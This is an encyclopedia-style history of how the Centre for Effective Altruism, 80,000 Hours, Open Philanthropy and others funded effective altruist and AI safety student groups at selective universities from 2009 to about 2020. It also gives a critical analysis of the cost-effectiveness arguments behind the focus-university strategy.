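# How effective altruist and AI safety groups chose which universities to fund: a history of the focus-university strategy

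## The organizations, the money and the argument for selective universities

The focus-university strategy is a way of recruiting people to a cause by giving student groups at a few selective universities priority for an organization's money and staff time. Effective altruist organizations recruited mainly at such universities from the late 2000s, at first through volunteers. In 2018 they began to pay organizers, the people (often students) who run the groups, and in 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism named 17 "focus universities" for priority funding. It dropped the programme a year later. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, then paid organizers at any university, including those running groups about the risks of advanced AI. Short lists of selective universities have returned since 2024.

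Important parts of the turn to AI safety groups came before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Stanford's AI safety group, for example, dates from the summer of 2022, according to a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023. A common account nonetheless attributes the turn to FTX's collapse, which removed one of the movement's largest donors.

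### The organizations and who paid for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Early on, this largely meant persuading graduates in rich countries to take high-paying jobs and give money away, for instance to buy mosquito nets for African countries with malaria. Global poverty later became a lower priority while the danger from AI rose towards the top, according to the Anchorage Daily News. Part of the shift came with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The movement has no common treasury, and its paid organizations depend on donations. *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report on 2025 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), lists "overdependence on a single funder", in practice Open Philanthropy, among the risks to the movement.

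Two organizations have been called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The first was an umbrella charity formed by 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It later became Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that gave several projects a legal home. One of those projects kept the name CEA, and it is the one involved in the campus programmes. It also runs conferences and an online forum and supports local groups. Open Philanthropy has funded it for many years. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records $460,000 to help it leave the British charity. CEA announced that move in January 2024 but had not completed it two years later, when it had 66 staff and operating costs of $21.8 million for 2025. It hoped to leave by the middle of 2026. The British charity expected to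 wind down afterwards, according to its accounts to June 2025 (EV UK, 2025).

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, gives career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. It was also part of Effective Ventures until it became independent on 1 April 2025. By then it had narrowed its main focus to careers that might help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in total donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor.

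Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By 18 November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Much of that went to causes unrelated to student groups, such as global health and farm animal welfare. The money for student groups came from a team that works on "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks. This work, also called field-building, is meant to bring more capable people into a field rather than to do the field's research.

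The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months. It was part of the FTX Foundation, whose main donor was FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and it funded projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it with a small team that included Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had helped to found Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts its grants at around $100 million before FTX collapsed and the team resigned.

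These organizations shared people as well as donors. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its new board included an Open Philanthropy staff member and CEA's chief operating officer (80,000 Hours, 2025). Claire Zabel, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, gave a testimonial for CEA's post advertising its main campus job. She also commented on a draft of CEA's announcement that it was ending the same programme. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small movement, but it means that many of the people who judged the campus programmes had also funded them or worked in them.

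### What a student group does in a term

Groups usually open a term with a talk. In September 2022, Gabriel Mukobi, the organizer of Stanford's AI safety group, emailed student mailing lists and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. Students who want more join an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course that lasts about eight weeks and, despite its name, pays no stipend. Groups often give participants free books, such as *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's survival.

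During the course, the organizer meets the keenest participants one to one to discuss their doubts and what they might do after graduating. Some then go on a retreat, a few days away with other members, and some apply to an EA Global conference or a smaller regional version, called EAGx. The CEA Groups Team reports that about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants to these conferences were accepted in 2024, as were about half of first-time undergraduate applicants to a 2025 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Funders use "group expenses" to mean retreats, food and sometimes a room of the group's own, but not the organizer's pay.

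In 2024 CEA set yearly targets for ten groups it was supporting closely. Each was to have at least 50 students finish the introductory fellowship, send 15 to 20 members to a conference and produce eight or more new "highly engaged EAs". CEA measures success by the number of these people, whom it defines as those who understand EA ideas, reason well and act on them, for example in choosing a career. Deciding who meets that definition takes a good deal of judgement. Under these targets, about one in six students who finish the fellowship would become highly engaged.

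Groups vary widely around this pattern. CEA knew of one that held a small conference every week of term, with shared working hours, seminars, a talk and a social, and drew about 70 people. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, found in 2026 that many EA groups at leading North American universities had one to three committed members. AI safety groups follow a similar calendar, but they replace general ethics with readings on AI risk and add training in machine learning. They do not ask members to commit to effective altruism.

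### The argument for selective universities

The advertisement that carried Zabel's testimonial has the fullest statement of the case. CEA wanted to hire "Campus Specialists", full-time staff who would build groups at the focus universities, and it had to persuade able graduates that this beat the other things they could do. Zabel wrote that top universities "may be the single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment". Her reasons and CEA's come down to four premises:

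1. A few people do most of the good.
2. Such people are concentrated at a few universities.
3. Students are still choosing their values and careers.
4. One organizer can redirect several careers.

The idea that a few people do most of the good assumes that impact follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of the cases makes up a large share of the total, as with wealth and unlike height. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the top fraction *p* of people accounts for *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total, where α is always above 1 and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α at 1.16, the top fifth produces about 80% of the total; with α at 3, it produces about 34%. CEA relied on a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year, and did not offer a distribution. The premise is false if contributions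 are spread fairly evenly, and it doesn't help recruiters if nobody can tell which 19-year-olds will end up in the tail. The estimate is also for a role, not for the particular person who fills it. If the next-best applicant would have done the job nearly as well, most of that value would have been created anyway.

The argument for selective universities depends on the proportion of students at each one who are exceptional. An organizer works on one campus at a time, so a university where one student in 50 is exceptional is a better posting than an equally large one where one in 500 is, even if most exceptional students attend universities of the second kind. Commenters on the CEA post disagreed about this. One pointed out that, in the United States, about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people who took their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities. Another replied that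 relative concentration mattered, not absolute numbers. A third doubted that German universities differ enough for the ranking to mean much, and added that a university can be excellent in computer science and mediocre in everything else. So the argument fails if talent is thinly spread, or if it clusters by department or city rather than by university. It also fails if admissions offices select for something, such as family advantage, that has little to do with the good a person later does.

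CEA also argued that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many career paths. This would be wrong if parents, debt or choice of degree had already fixed students' plans before they arrived, or if students changed their minds easily but then changed them back, for example when a bank offered them a good job. People in mid-career might be just as willing to change paths, and they already have skills. CEA also conceded that someone who expects the pivotal moment for AI within five to ten years may think that students will mature too late to matter.

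The arithmetic rests largely on the claim that one organizer can redirect several careers. CEA estimated that the best campuses produced eight to ten highly engaged people a year, and thought the best Campus Specialists could reach ten. It then assumed $2 million of additional value per person per year, a 40-year career and a 20% discount rate, and calculated a present value of about $80 million for each year's ten recruits. A simple annuity calculation with those figures gives nearly $100 million, and adding about a year's delay before the work starts would bring the result close to CEA's. At that discount rate, a little over half of the value comes from the first four years, so the estimate depends mostly on what recruits do soon after they start and hardly at all on how long their careers last.

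CEA said the true figure was lower because some of the ten would have ended up in the same work without help. It expected the total to fall "several-fold" once it counted only counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. The premise is false if this adjustment removes nearly all of the total, which could quite easily happen because the students most likely to join an EA group are also the most likely to look for such careers on their own. It is also false if the organizer gives up work worth as much as the careers redirected. Zabel thought recruiting was worth more, and generally advised strong community-builders to do it instead of earning money to donate, even if they could have given more than $500,000 a year.

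The four quantities multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, the programme is worth little. Only the claim about concentration favours selective universities. A funder who doubted it but accepted the rest would pay organizers at any university. Open Philanthropy did this from 2022, although CEA insisted at the handover that all the funders were as keen on focus universities as before. The argument works equally well for AI safety, which helps to explain how easily funding moved there from effective altruism. Kairos, an organization founded in 2024 to support AI safety groups, wrote in 2026 that it assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent" and planned to start more groups at top universities.

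### The programmes from 2011 to 2026

Responsibility for funding university groups changed hands several times. CEA had paid organizers through its Community Building Grants since 2018. In 2021 it restricted the university grants to its 17 focus universities and sent organizers elsewhere to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker. That fund stopped supporting most university groups once Open Philanthropy's fellowship existed, as EA Infrastructure Fund's *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* explains. Open Philanthropy handed EA groups back to CEA at the end of 2024. It closed the rest of its program on 22 July 2025, when AI safety groups passed to Kairos, according to the notice in Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. The newest entrant is NEST, the Network for EA Support & Training, which Reardon and Sarah Bluhm announced in June 2026.

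CEA and Kairos are both listed below as funders, but both have received money from Open Philanthropy, so some of their grant money came indirectly from Tuna and Moskovitz.

| Years | Programme | Who paid | Universities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | Student chapters | Mostly unpaid volunteers | Oxford, Cambridge and some American universities |
| 2018–2021 | Community Building Grants | CEA | No fixed list; also cities and countries |
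| 2021–2022 | Community Building Grants for focus universities, then the Campus Specialist programme | CEA | The 17 focus universities |
| From 2021, since closed | Grants for organizers | EA Infrastructure Fund | Universities outside the 17 |
| February–November 2022 | FTX Future Fund | FTX Foundation | No list of universities |
| 2022–2025 | University Organizer Fellowship | Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | Any; EA groups only until the end of 2024 |
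| From July 2024 | Pilot of closer support for EA groups | CEA | Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford, Cambridge |
| From 2025 | Group funding for EA groups | CEA | Any |
| From July 2025 | Pathfinder Fellowship | Kairos | Any, for AI safety groups |
| From June 2026 | NEST | NEST | Seven, from a longer list of selective universities |

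## Volunteer chapters and 80,000 Hours at Oxford, Cambridge and American universities, 2009 to 2017

Effective altruism began at Oxford, and most of its early groups elsewhere grew up at other selective universities. Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, founded the movement in 2009, according to The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out*. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* lists among the movement's influences a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, "Famine, Affluence and Morality", in which he argues that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve suffering abroad.

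80,000 Hours began in 2011 as a group of student volunteers with no budget. Late that year, its members met with those of Giving What We Can to name their umbrella charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". Until then, people had talked of "optimal philanthropy" or "rational altruism". The encyclopedia entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* treats the choice as the first use of "effective altruism" in its current sense.

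### Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge and in the United States

The founders were already at Oxford, so nobody had to decide to recruit there. Matt Gibb, a doctoral student in computational biology, went to an 80,000 Hours talk and heard the case for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He became one of six founding volunteers. Abbie Taylor, a medical student, went to a careers event as an excuse to miss a religious talk with friends, then volunteered for 80,000 Hours and drew hundreds of people to its events. Both appear in 80,000 Hours' *Studies of career change*, a collection of 27 cases, most of which the organization picked as its most impressive.

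Cambridge had its own student group, 80,000 Hours: Cambridge, which hosted career workshops. 80,000 Hours' *Make your career matter* advertised one of them, a day of short talks and exercises about what makes work satisfying, which careers do the most good and how to get a useful first job. Over 100 people had attended the workshop when it ran in January and May, and one called it "the first careers workshop I haven't hated".

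American groups started more slowly. Harvard's undergraduate group dates from about 2013 and struggled at first to attract students, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* Its co-president, Ben Kuhn, wrote in 2014 that the idea had "seemed crazy". Stanford also had a group by 2013. Yale's began in 2014, after one of its founders heard Singer lecture at the law school on how to donate effectively. An early member told The Yale Herald that it was mostly "a few philosophy professors and some college kids who were excited". Members held fundraisers and "giving games", in which passers-by were given a little money to donate to a charity of their choice.

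Apart from the university's funding for student activities, the Yale group's only outside income in its first year was $300 for the giving games.

Groups also formed outside the most famous universities. Denison, a small liberal arts college in Ohio, had an early one, and 80,000 Hours claimed to have changed the plans of students at Warwick and in Germany. Having one committed student mattered more to a group than its university's prestige. But speakers from Oxford tended to visit universities such as Princeton and MIT, where the students they met included Sam Bankman-Fried.

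### The Berkeley course of 2015

In spring 2015 Ajeya Cotra and Oliver Habryka, students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a course on effective altruism through the university's programme of student-led classes. Good Ventures gave them $10,000 for it. The main record is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley, June 19, 2015* (2015), notes from a follow-up interview with the two teachers and two other members of the campus EA club. The club had four members at the time and held no events.

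Each student received $20 a week to give to one of two charities. On some days they chose alone, and on others they had to agree in small groups. Once the whole class argued for more than an hour over whether to fund the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing, or the Iodine Global Network. For a final project, small groups competed to find a use for the rest of the grant that would do more good than a simple donation. The winners proposed events at which Berkeley students would take the Giving What We Can pledge. A losing group wanted to fund joint research with organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI.

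The teachers had planned to split the money equally between the weekly donations and the project. Only 18 students applied, all of them got in, and attendance settled at 12 to 15. The donations therefore used about 30% of the grant, leaving the rest for the project. The notes mention no pay for the teachers.

Some students took the pledge. Six were due to join the club to carry out the winning project, and the organizers expected four or five of them to be fairly active. They thought the others were unlikely to stay involved. Many students had already chosen their majors and had somewhat altruistic career plans, so the course probably changed few careers. Cotra and Habryka surveyed the class at the start but never completed the survey they had planned for the end, so these results are mostly the teachers' impressions.

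The two teachers disagreed about why the course had gone well. Habryka thought the choice of students mattered most, while Cotra mostly credited discussion and existing friendships. They had taught only one class and turned no applicants away, so there was no way to tell who was right. Although Berkeley had already selected its students, both teachers wanted more applicants next time so that they could pick those with more ability, more sympathy for EA and preferably a strong quantitative background.

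### The 107 career changes

80,000 Hours counted 107 people whose plans it believed it had changed by December 2013. It explained its method in *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, part of its annual review. To qualify, people had to report a shift of at least 20 percentage points in how likely they were to pursue some mission, cause or next step, and credit 80,000 Hours with the shift. Staff also had to be able to identify the information that caused it. Someone whose chance of going to medical school rose from 55% to 75% after reading an article would just qualify.

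Fifty-eight of the cases came from a survey, 20 from an evaluation of the coaching service and 19 from a blog post. Staff added another 10 from their own knowledge.

The definition included some small changes. One person in a random sample of 20 still intended to work in public health but now planned to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended. A maths student was still doing the same degree but could "now imagine" earning to give. Others made much bigger changes, such as leaving a conventional career to work at CEA. 80,000 Hours also tried a stricter test, which counted only people who would choose their careers mainly by impact, consider a wide range of options and stay closely involved in the movement. It judged that 12 of the 107 had plausibly become "dedicated members" in this sense because of its work. This category is close to what CEA later called highly engaged EAs.

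80,000 Hours said that "the majority" of the 107 had attended Oxford, Cambridge or Ivy League universities, but gave no count. The share from selective universities in general must have been higher, since the Ivy League excludes MIT and Stanford. This is weak evidence that such students are easier to persuade or do more good afterwards, because 80,000 Hours had started in Oxford and in 2011 mainly influenced people its founders already knew. It had hardly looked elsewhere, so it would have found a majority from these universities even if students at others were just as promising.

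The cost estimate combines £147,000 of spending with £233,000 for about 13 years of labour, valued at what the team could have donated from paid jobs. These add up to £380,000, although the document gives the total as £370,000 in one passage and £350,000 in another. 80,000 Hours put the cost at about £3,500 per changed plan, which is roughly right for any of these totals. Dividing the full cost among only the 12 dedicated members would give around £30,000 each.

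80,000 Hours was more than 80% confident that the changes were worth the money. In one of its arguments, it expected that the 39 people who were earning to give would donate an extra £700,000 over three years because of its advice. The five largest donors accounted for £565,000 of that, so most of the claimed return depended on five people's predictions of their own income and generosity.

Self-reports can establish that people believed 80,000 Hours had influenced them, but not what they would have done otherwise. Respondents also had reasons to answer favourably, since many were supporters and about a quarter knew the staff personally. They may also have credited 80,000 Hours with changes that friends elsewhere in the movement would have brought about anyway. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had more likely overstated than understated its influence, and considered running a randomised trial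 of its coaching. It found that most people had begun to act on their new plans, and that many of the rest were still at university and had not yet had the chance.

### Workshops, target universities and AI safety in 2016

Three years later, recruitment was larger and more deliberate. In its December annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) mentioned 12 "target universities" without naming them. That autumn, staff signed up 10,000 students at these universities for a newsletter, mainly at freshers' fair stalls. Over the year they also gave 48 career workshops to more than 2,000 people, most of them at universities in the global top 20. About one in ten attendees later reported a significant change of plan.

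80,000 Hours chose this audience mostly for practical reasons. Its staff understood graduates in their twenties better than older people and had more credibility with them. These graduates were also about to choose careers and were easy to find through outreach at top universities. 80,000 Hours preferred talented students because it thought that, "given our current society", they were best placed to solve global problems. It cited a survey by the researcher Jonathan Wai, which found that about 40% of the American elite, including billionaires and senators, went to elite schools. This figure supports recruiting at elite schools to reach influential people, but it does not measure whether graduates of those schools are more altruistic.

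AI safety was already a large part of this work. In the 2014 sample of 20, three people had become more likely to work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The following year 80,000 Hours concluded that AI safety was short of technical researchers. It published a guide to the career, offered individual advice and found a machine learning researcher as a mentor. By the end of 2016 it had identified 46 people heading for AI safety research. All had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risk, wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours.

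The figure of 46 counts intentions, though one person had taken a job at a leading AI company and another had joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Still, 80,000 Hours was directing students towards AI safety about three years before FTX was founded and six years before it collapsed.

Some of these students had come through the volunteer groups. Chris Cundy, who helped run 80,000 Hours: Cambridge, dropped his plan for a physics doctorate and turned to machine learning. Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate, discovered effective altruism at an event that Harvard's group ran in 2014. She gave up her plan to study medicine after reading 80,000 Hours' articles and attending its workshop in Boston. 80,000 Hours presented her as one of its best examples, and she agreed that it had been pivotal. The Harvard volunteers could reasonably have counted her as a success too, as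 could her professors, who had told her that the career was practical.

### What 80,000 Hours paid for

80,000 Hours considered building its own campus workforce. It calculated that ten full-time staff, each giving 30 workshops a year to about 50 people, could reach 15,000 students for £800,000. That would be about 30% of the undergraduates who make career decisions each year at the world's top 20 universities. But it decided to focus on its online guide, which was easier to expand and did not commit it to a large staff. It left local community building mainly to CEA.

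80,000 Hours' role in the campus groups was to give advice, hold workshops, make introductions and argue that changing a student's career was worth a lot of money. It also took on interns. Jacob Nebel, a philosophy student at Princeton, heard one of its talks there and later gave up a hedge fund internship to spend two months with it in Oxford.

Neither the 2014 study nor the 2016 review records a payment to anyone for running a student group. The closest item is £15,040 for "workshop expenses and student groups" in the provisional budget for 2017, which was under 2% of the total and less than a quarter of what 80,000 Hours expected to spend on each full-time employee. The 2014 study values volunteers' time at £2 to £10 an hour, but only to estimate what else they could have done with it. 80,000 Hours did encourage people to become organizers, and three of the 32 career changes it rated most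 highly in 2015 and 2016 were moves into running an EA student group.

### The lapse of the Stanford group

A volunteer group could disappear when a few people graduated. In July 2015, when Stanford's group was doing well, Alex Richard described its history in *Stanford EA history and lessons learned*. The university had taken more than two years to approve the group, partly because staff disliked its close ties to an outside organization called THINK. No meeting in the first year drew more than four people. Richard thought that many groups closed at this stage because their founders became discouraged, and that friendship among the first members was crucial to getting through it. About a quarter of the regulars came from notices on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a website about rationality, while emails to strangers brought in one person.

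By 2015 the group met twice a week and drew 20 to 25 people. Richard expected the next difficulty to come when the original members graduated.

The group "went dark in 2016", according to *A huge opportunity for impact*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's advertisement for its Campus Specialist jobs. Members graduated and moved away, and for a few years only one was active. The group still held some events, but nobody new became deeply involved. CEA cited this to argue for full-time paid staff, and wrote that the movement had probably lost "a few Bucks, Claires, Carolines, Kelseys, and Nates", referring to people who were members in 2015.

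The explanation is believable, especially because Richard had foreseen the problem. The estimate of what the movement lost is much less reliable. The group that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admired had developed without paid staff, and one unusually strong set of students is weak evidence of what each later year would have produced. CEA staff conceded in a footnote that the "lost" people were probably doing impactful things anyway, though they thought these people could do better inside the movement. One of the people named, "Caroline", is presumably Caroline Ellison, who commented on Richard's draft and later ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of FTX's collapse.

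Stanford's group recovered before the Campus Specialist programme began. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student there from 2015 to 2020, did a lot to organize and improve it, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. CEA had by then started paying some organizers elsewhere through its Community Building Grants, but only for a year at a time, which made it hard for them to plan beyond the next group of graduates.

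## The first paid organizers: Community Building Grants, 2018 to 2020

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began offering to pay people to run local groups in February 2018. Individuals and groups could apply for between $5,000 and $100,000, and there was no list of eligible universities or countries (CEA, *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*, 2018). The programme still exists, mainly for city and national groups, but CEA moved grant evaluation to its EA Funds arm in 2026 (CEA, *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*).

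### Applying for a grant

The default grant for full-time work was $35,000 for one organizer's living costs over a year, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. Grants could last from three months to a year. Each quarter, CEA paid an instalment and asked for a short report and an itemized list of spending. It also asked for a full report at the end of the grant. The organizers did not become CEA employees, and CEA could stop paying anyone who broke the agreed terms.

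First-round applicants had a month to send in a CV, a description of their group and a proposal. Harri Besceli, who ran the programme until 2021, held a second interview with those who passed the first. CEA scored applicants on their skills and general ability, their understanding of effective altruism and community building, and the potential of their group. It weighted the three scores equally but did not decide by the total alone, and it asked for references in borderline cases. Most grants began that October.

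CEA also asked whether it would be excited to have ten or a hundred more people like a given organizer, a rule of thumb inspired by advice from the start-up investor Y Combinator. In groups, it looked for a core of members who understood the ideas well and would help out. Attendance mattered less, so CEA could rate a group of 20 committed people above one that drew 200 to a talk. These tests depended heavily on the judgement of a few staff, and applicants could not tell from them how good they had to be.

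### Why CEA wanted paid staff in a few groups

CEA had previously rejected similar plans for three reasons. The movement had been too small for many local groups to attract enough regular members. The best organizers could do valuable work elsewhere. And paying someone could entrench a mediocre group, because people rarely start a second group where one already exists.

By 2018 the movement had grown, and some groups had impressed CEA with the people they produced. Donors had more money, but organizations were still short of able staff, so CEA hoped the grants would "turn money into talent". Its answer to the worry about entrenchment was weaker. It planned to tell organizers that the grants were an experiment, partly to find out whether they should keep doing the job full-time.

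CEA chose to fund only a few groups because it believed that impact was heavy-tailed across groups, and that the best were among the larger, established ones. Earlier support had mostly gone into starting new groups or giving a little help to many. CEA now wanted to help a small number of promising groups move from volunteers to paid staff. It later made much the same argument about universities, but in 2018 it was choosing between groups, and a university's ranking was not among the criteria. In the first round, it funded a full-time organizer in Estonia but nobody at Harvard, Princeton or MIT. It did not say whether anyone at those universities had applied.

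### Who received the money

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported 22 offers in the first round, worth $623,000 in total. This was much more than it had expected to give, because the applicants were better than it had anticipated and it had become less worried about indirect harm. It did not report the number of applicants, but by late 2019 it had accepted between half and four-fifths of applications, depending on the region, so the first round probably had 30 or 40 applicants.

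Four of the offers covered projects or general expenses. The other 18 paid people to run groups, as follows. The last column counts a part-time post as half a full-time one.

| Type of group | Groups | Share of paid staff time |
|---|---|---|
| National | Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 47% |
| City | Berlin, Freiburg, Geneva, London, Madison, Melbourne, Montreal, Toronto | 38% |
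| University | Cambridge, Oxford | 15% |

The division is not exact, since Freiburg and Madison are university towns and their groups probably included many students. Even so, most of the money went to groups not attached to a university. Geneva received the most staff time: two full-time organizers for a year.

By October 2019, groups in Europe had received about 90% of the staff time the programme had paid for, although they made up only about half of the movement's groups. This was mainly because more Europeans applied. CEA had advertised the first round lightly, and Besceli had already spoken to about half of the people who applied over the programme's first two years. Their applications succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. They may have understood better what CEA wanted, but a programme that relied on its staff's contacts was likely to miss good organizers elsewhere.

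Some readers of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s Forum post were surprised that nobody was paid to organize in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many effective altruists live. One applicant from Berkeley replied that CEA had initially turned her down for lack of data. In December 2018, CEA gave her community space $14,000 towards its rent.

A second round closed on 18 February 2019, according to *EA Community Building Grants applications open* by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Staff assessed dozens of applications and made ten grants worth $463,000, according to *CEA update, June 2019* (2019). Yale got a full-time post for four months, and Stanford got a part-time post for a year. Together, these two posts made up less than 3% of all the staff time CEA had paid for by October 2019.

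*CEA's 2019 Annual Review* reports 30 grants totaling $874,962 for the year. CEA had provided most of the money itself but was now trying to raise it from outside donors. In September 2019 Open Philanthropy gave CEA $1,755,921 for general support and for these grants.

### Oxford, Cambridge and Czechia

Oxford's group first received funding for one full-time post for a year, plus some money for expenses. In October 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) renewed the group's funding for another year at 1.6 full-time posts, according to its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019). CEA also funded a full-time post at the Student Career Planning Project, which had grown out of the Oxford group. In 2020, 179 people took part in Oxford's "In Depth Fellowship", a more advanced course than the introductory one. CEA hired one of the group's organizers part-time to develop the course further.

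Cambridge also started with one full-time post, and its renewal funded 1.5 posts for a year. In 2020 CEA ran separate open hiring rounds for Cambridge and New York, which together produced three full-time organizers. CEA thought these grants probably would not have happened without its help in finding people. Cambridge needed that help even though it had a famous university, an established group and a willing funder.

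The Czech national group had two part-time organizers in the first year, who together filled roughly one full-time post. CEA renewed its grant for a year at 1.9 posts and added money for a community space, so the group received more than the one at either English university. The group had also hosted and helped organize CEA's first retreat for grant recipients, in September 2018.

CEA did not publish what each group was paid. At the first round's average of about $3,900 per month of full-time work, the renewals would have cost about $75,000 for Oxford, $70,000 for Cambridge and $90,000 for Czechia, not counting the community space. The Czech figure may be too high, since salaries there were probably lower. National groups often also supported smaller groups in their countries, but CEA's main measure of success did not directly count this work.

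### Counting careers

CEA measured the first year's success mainly by how many members got at least as far as an interview for internships or graduate programmes in its priority areas. After that, it planned to count members who went on to work in those areas. It based its list of qualifying roles on the careers that 80,000 Hours recommended. CEA recognised that these measures might lead organizers to push members towards jobs that did not suit them, or to recruit on too large a scale, so it promised to consider other achievements, such as helping another group, case by case.

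One commenter objected that the list would reward almost only work on the far future. In the movement's survey, 54% of respondents had named animal welfare, global poverty, mental health or climate change as the top cause. CEA replied that it would probably count anyone working at an organization on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included charities for animals and the global poor.

Another commenter asked whether the measure was based on the assumption that members would be young. CEA agreed that younger people were more likely to change careers, but said that some senior jobs would count too. Any group could apply for a grant, but a group full of undergraduates could much more easily produce applicants for internships and graduate programmes. The grants therefore favoured university groups well before CEA had a list of focus universities.

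By the 2019 renewals, staff were using a looser test. They looked for members who had large opportunities to do good and whose group had strongly influenced them. Evidence of such opportunities could be an offer from an organization like those on the 80,000 Hours job board, a well-considered career plan, or a good impression in person. CEA relied largely on members' own reports to judge the group's influence. Besceli said the grants varied a lot in impact, but that CEA had not yet explicitly compared the groups with each other. When asked which kinds of grant worked best, he agreed the information would be useful but could not say when he would share it.

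*CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) gives the fullest results. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of the larger grants in 2019, and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It then rated how much difference the group had probably made to each of the 86, and found three strong cases, 19 moderate ones and 64 weak ones.

One of the strong cases was a researcher at a longtermist organization who had attended more than 20 of their group's events in a year. A group retreat had led to new friends, technical workshops and coaching from 80,000 Hours. The researcher had also excelled in a top technical degree and had offers from prestigious companies, so they might have found similar work without the group.

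Even if those ten grants had used all the money for 2019, each strong or moderate case would have cost about $40,000. That is cheap if CEA was right about the difference the groups made. But CEA had no comparison group, and fewer people answered the survey than it had expected.

### A shift towards universities in 2020

In 2020 the programme cost $1.32 million and paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time posts across 20 groups. Nine grants went to groups that had not had one before. New grants went to Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT, among others. CEA said it had increased its focus on recruiting students through university groups.

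CEA cited Stanford as an example of what a paid organizer could do. Two years earlier, the Stanford group had a small committee, and one of its main activities was discussing a book. With Kuhan Jeyapragasan working full-time, it had a 13-person committee, programmes on AI safety and biosecurity, and 195 people in its introductory fellowships, including some from other universities. CEA gave him much of the credit, but also noted that several committed graduate students had joined and that the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which ran a summer research programme, had started at about the same time as his grant.

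At Brown, Emma Abele's group went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year, more than four times the yearly target that CEA set in 2024 for the groups it supported most closely. The group's organizer reported the count, and organizers who depend on renewed funding have a reason to count generously.

By the end of the year, CEA was already using the term "focus university". It was testing a new version of the introductory fellowship with about 200 students at six focus universities: Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Yale, MIT and Brown.

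### Short grants and too little support

In 2018 CEA said it might fund particularly successful groups for more than a year, but none of the renewals it announced in October 2019 was for more than 12 months. An organizer who started in October therefore had about one academic year to show results before reapplying, while a first-year student who joined that autumn might not look for a job until two or three years later.

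Organizers also received less help than they expected. In *Mistakes we've made*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledges that many had hoped for coaching or professional development, and that it had been too optimistic about what its staff could provide. At the start of 2019, CEA had 20 employees and about ten major projects. Between 2016 and 2019 it had five chief executives or executive directors, who had different plans for the organization.

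CEA also gave out much less money than it had announced. *CEA is fundraising for 2019* mentions a budget of $3.7 million for Community Building Grants and EA Grants, a separate programme that funded individuals and projects. The Community Building Grants made in 2019 came to less than a quarter of that. Overstating the budget could do harm because other donors might assume that CEA was already funding every good organizer. *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* (Glass, 2019) reports that two other organizations had stopped supporting organizers directly by July 2019.

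CEA planned to review the programme's impact in the first half of 2019, then postponed the review to the end of the year. The 86 cases it published in December 2020 partly substituted for this review. CEA said that "strategic uncertainty" had slowed its work with groups in the first half of 2020.

### The closure of August 2020

CEA had been cutting back on new grants since October 2019, when it expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 to new recipients by the end of the year. It had raised slightly less than it hoped, was still choosing a permanent chief executive, and wanted enough in reserve to renew existing grants. It also thought some grants did far more good than others and preferred to concentrate on the more effective ones.

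In July 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would stop taking new applications for Community Building Grants on 28 August. Staff wanted time to improve how they assessed applications and measured impact. Existing recipients could still apply for renewal, and CEA would consider urgent requests. The programme had one full-time staff member and half of a manager's time, and CEA later said that renewals, enquiries and hiring rounds had taken up much of that time.

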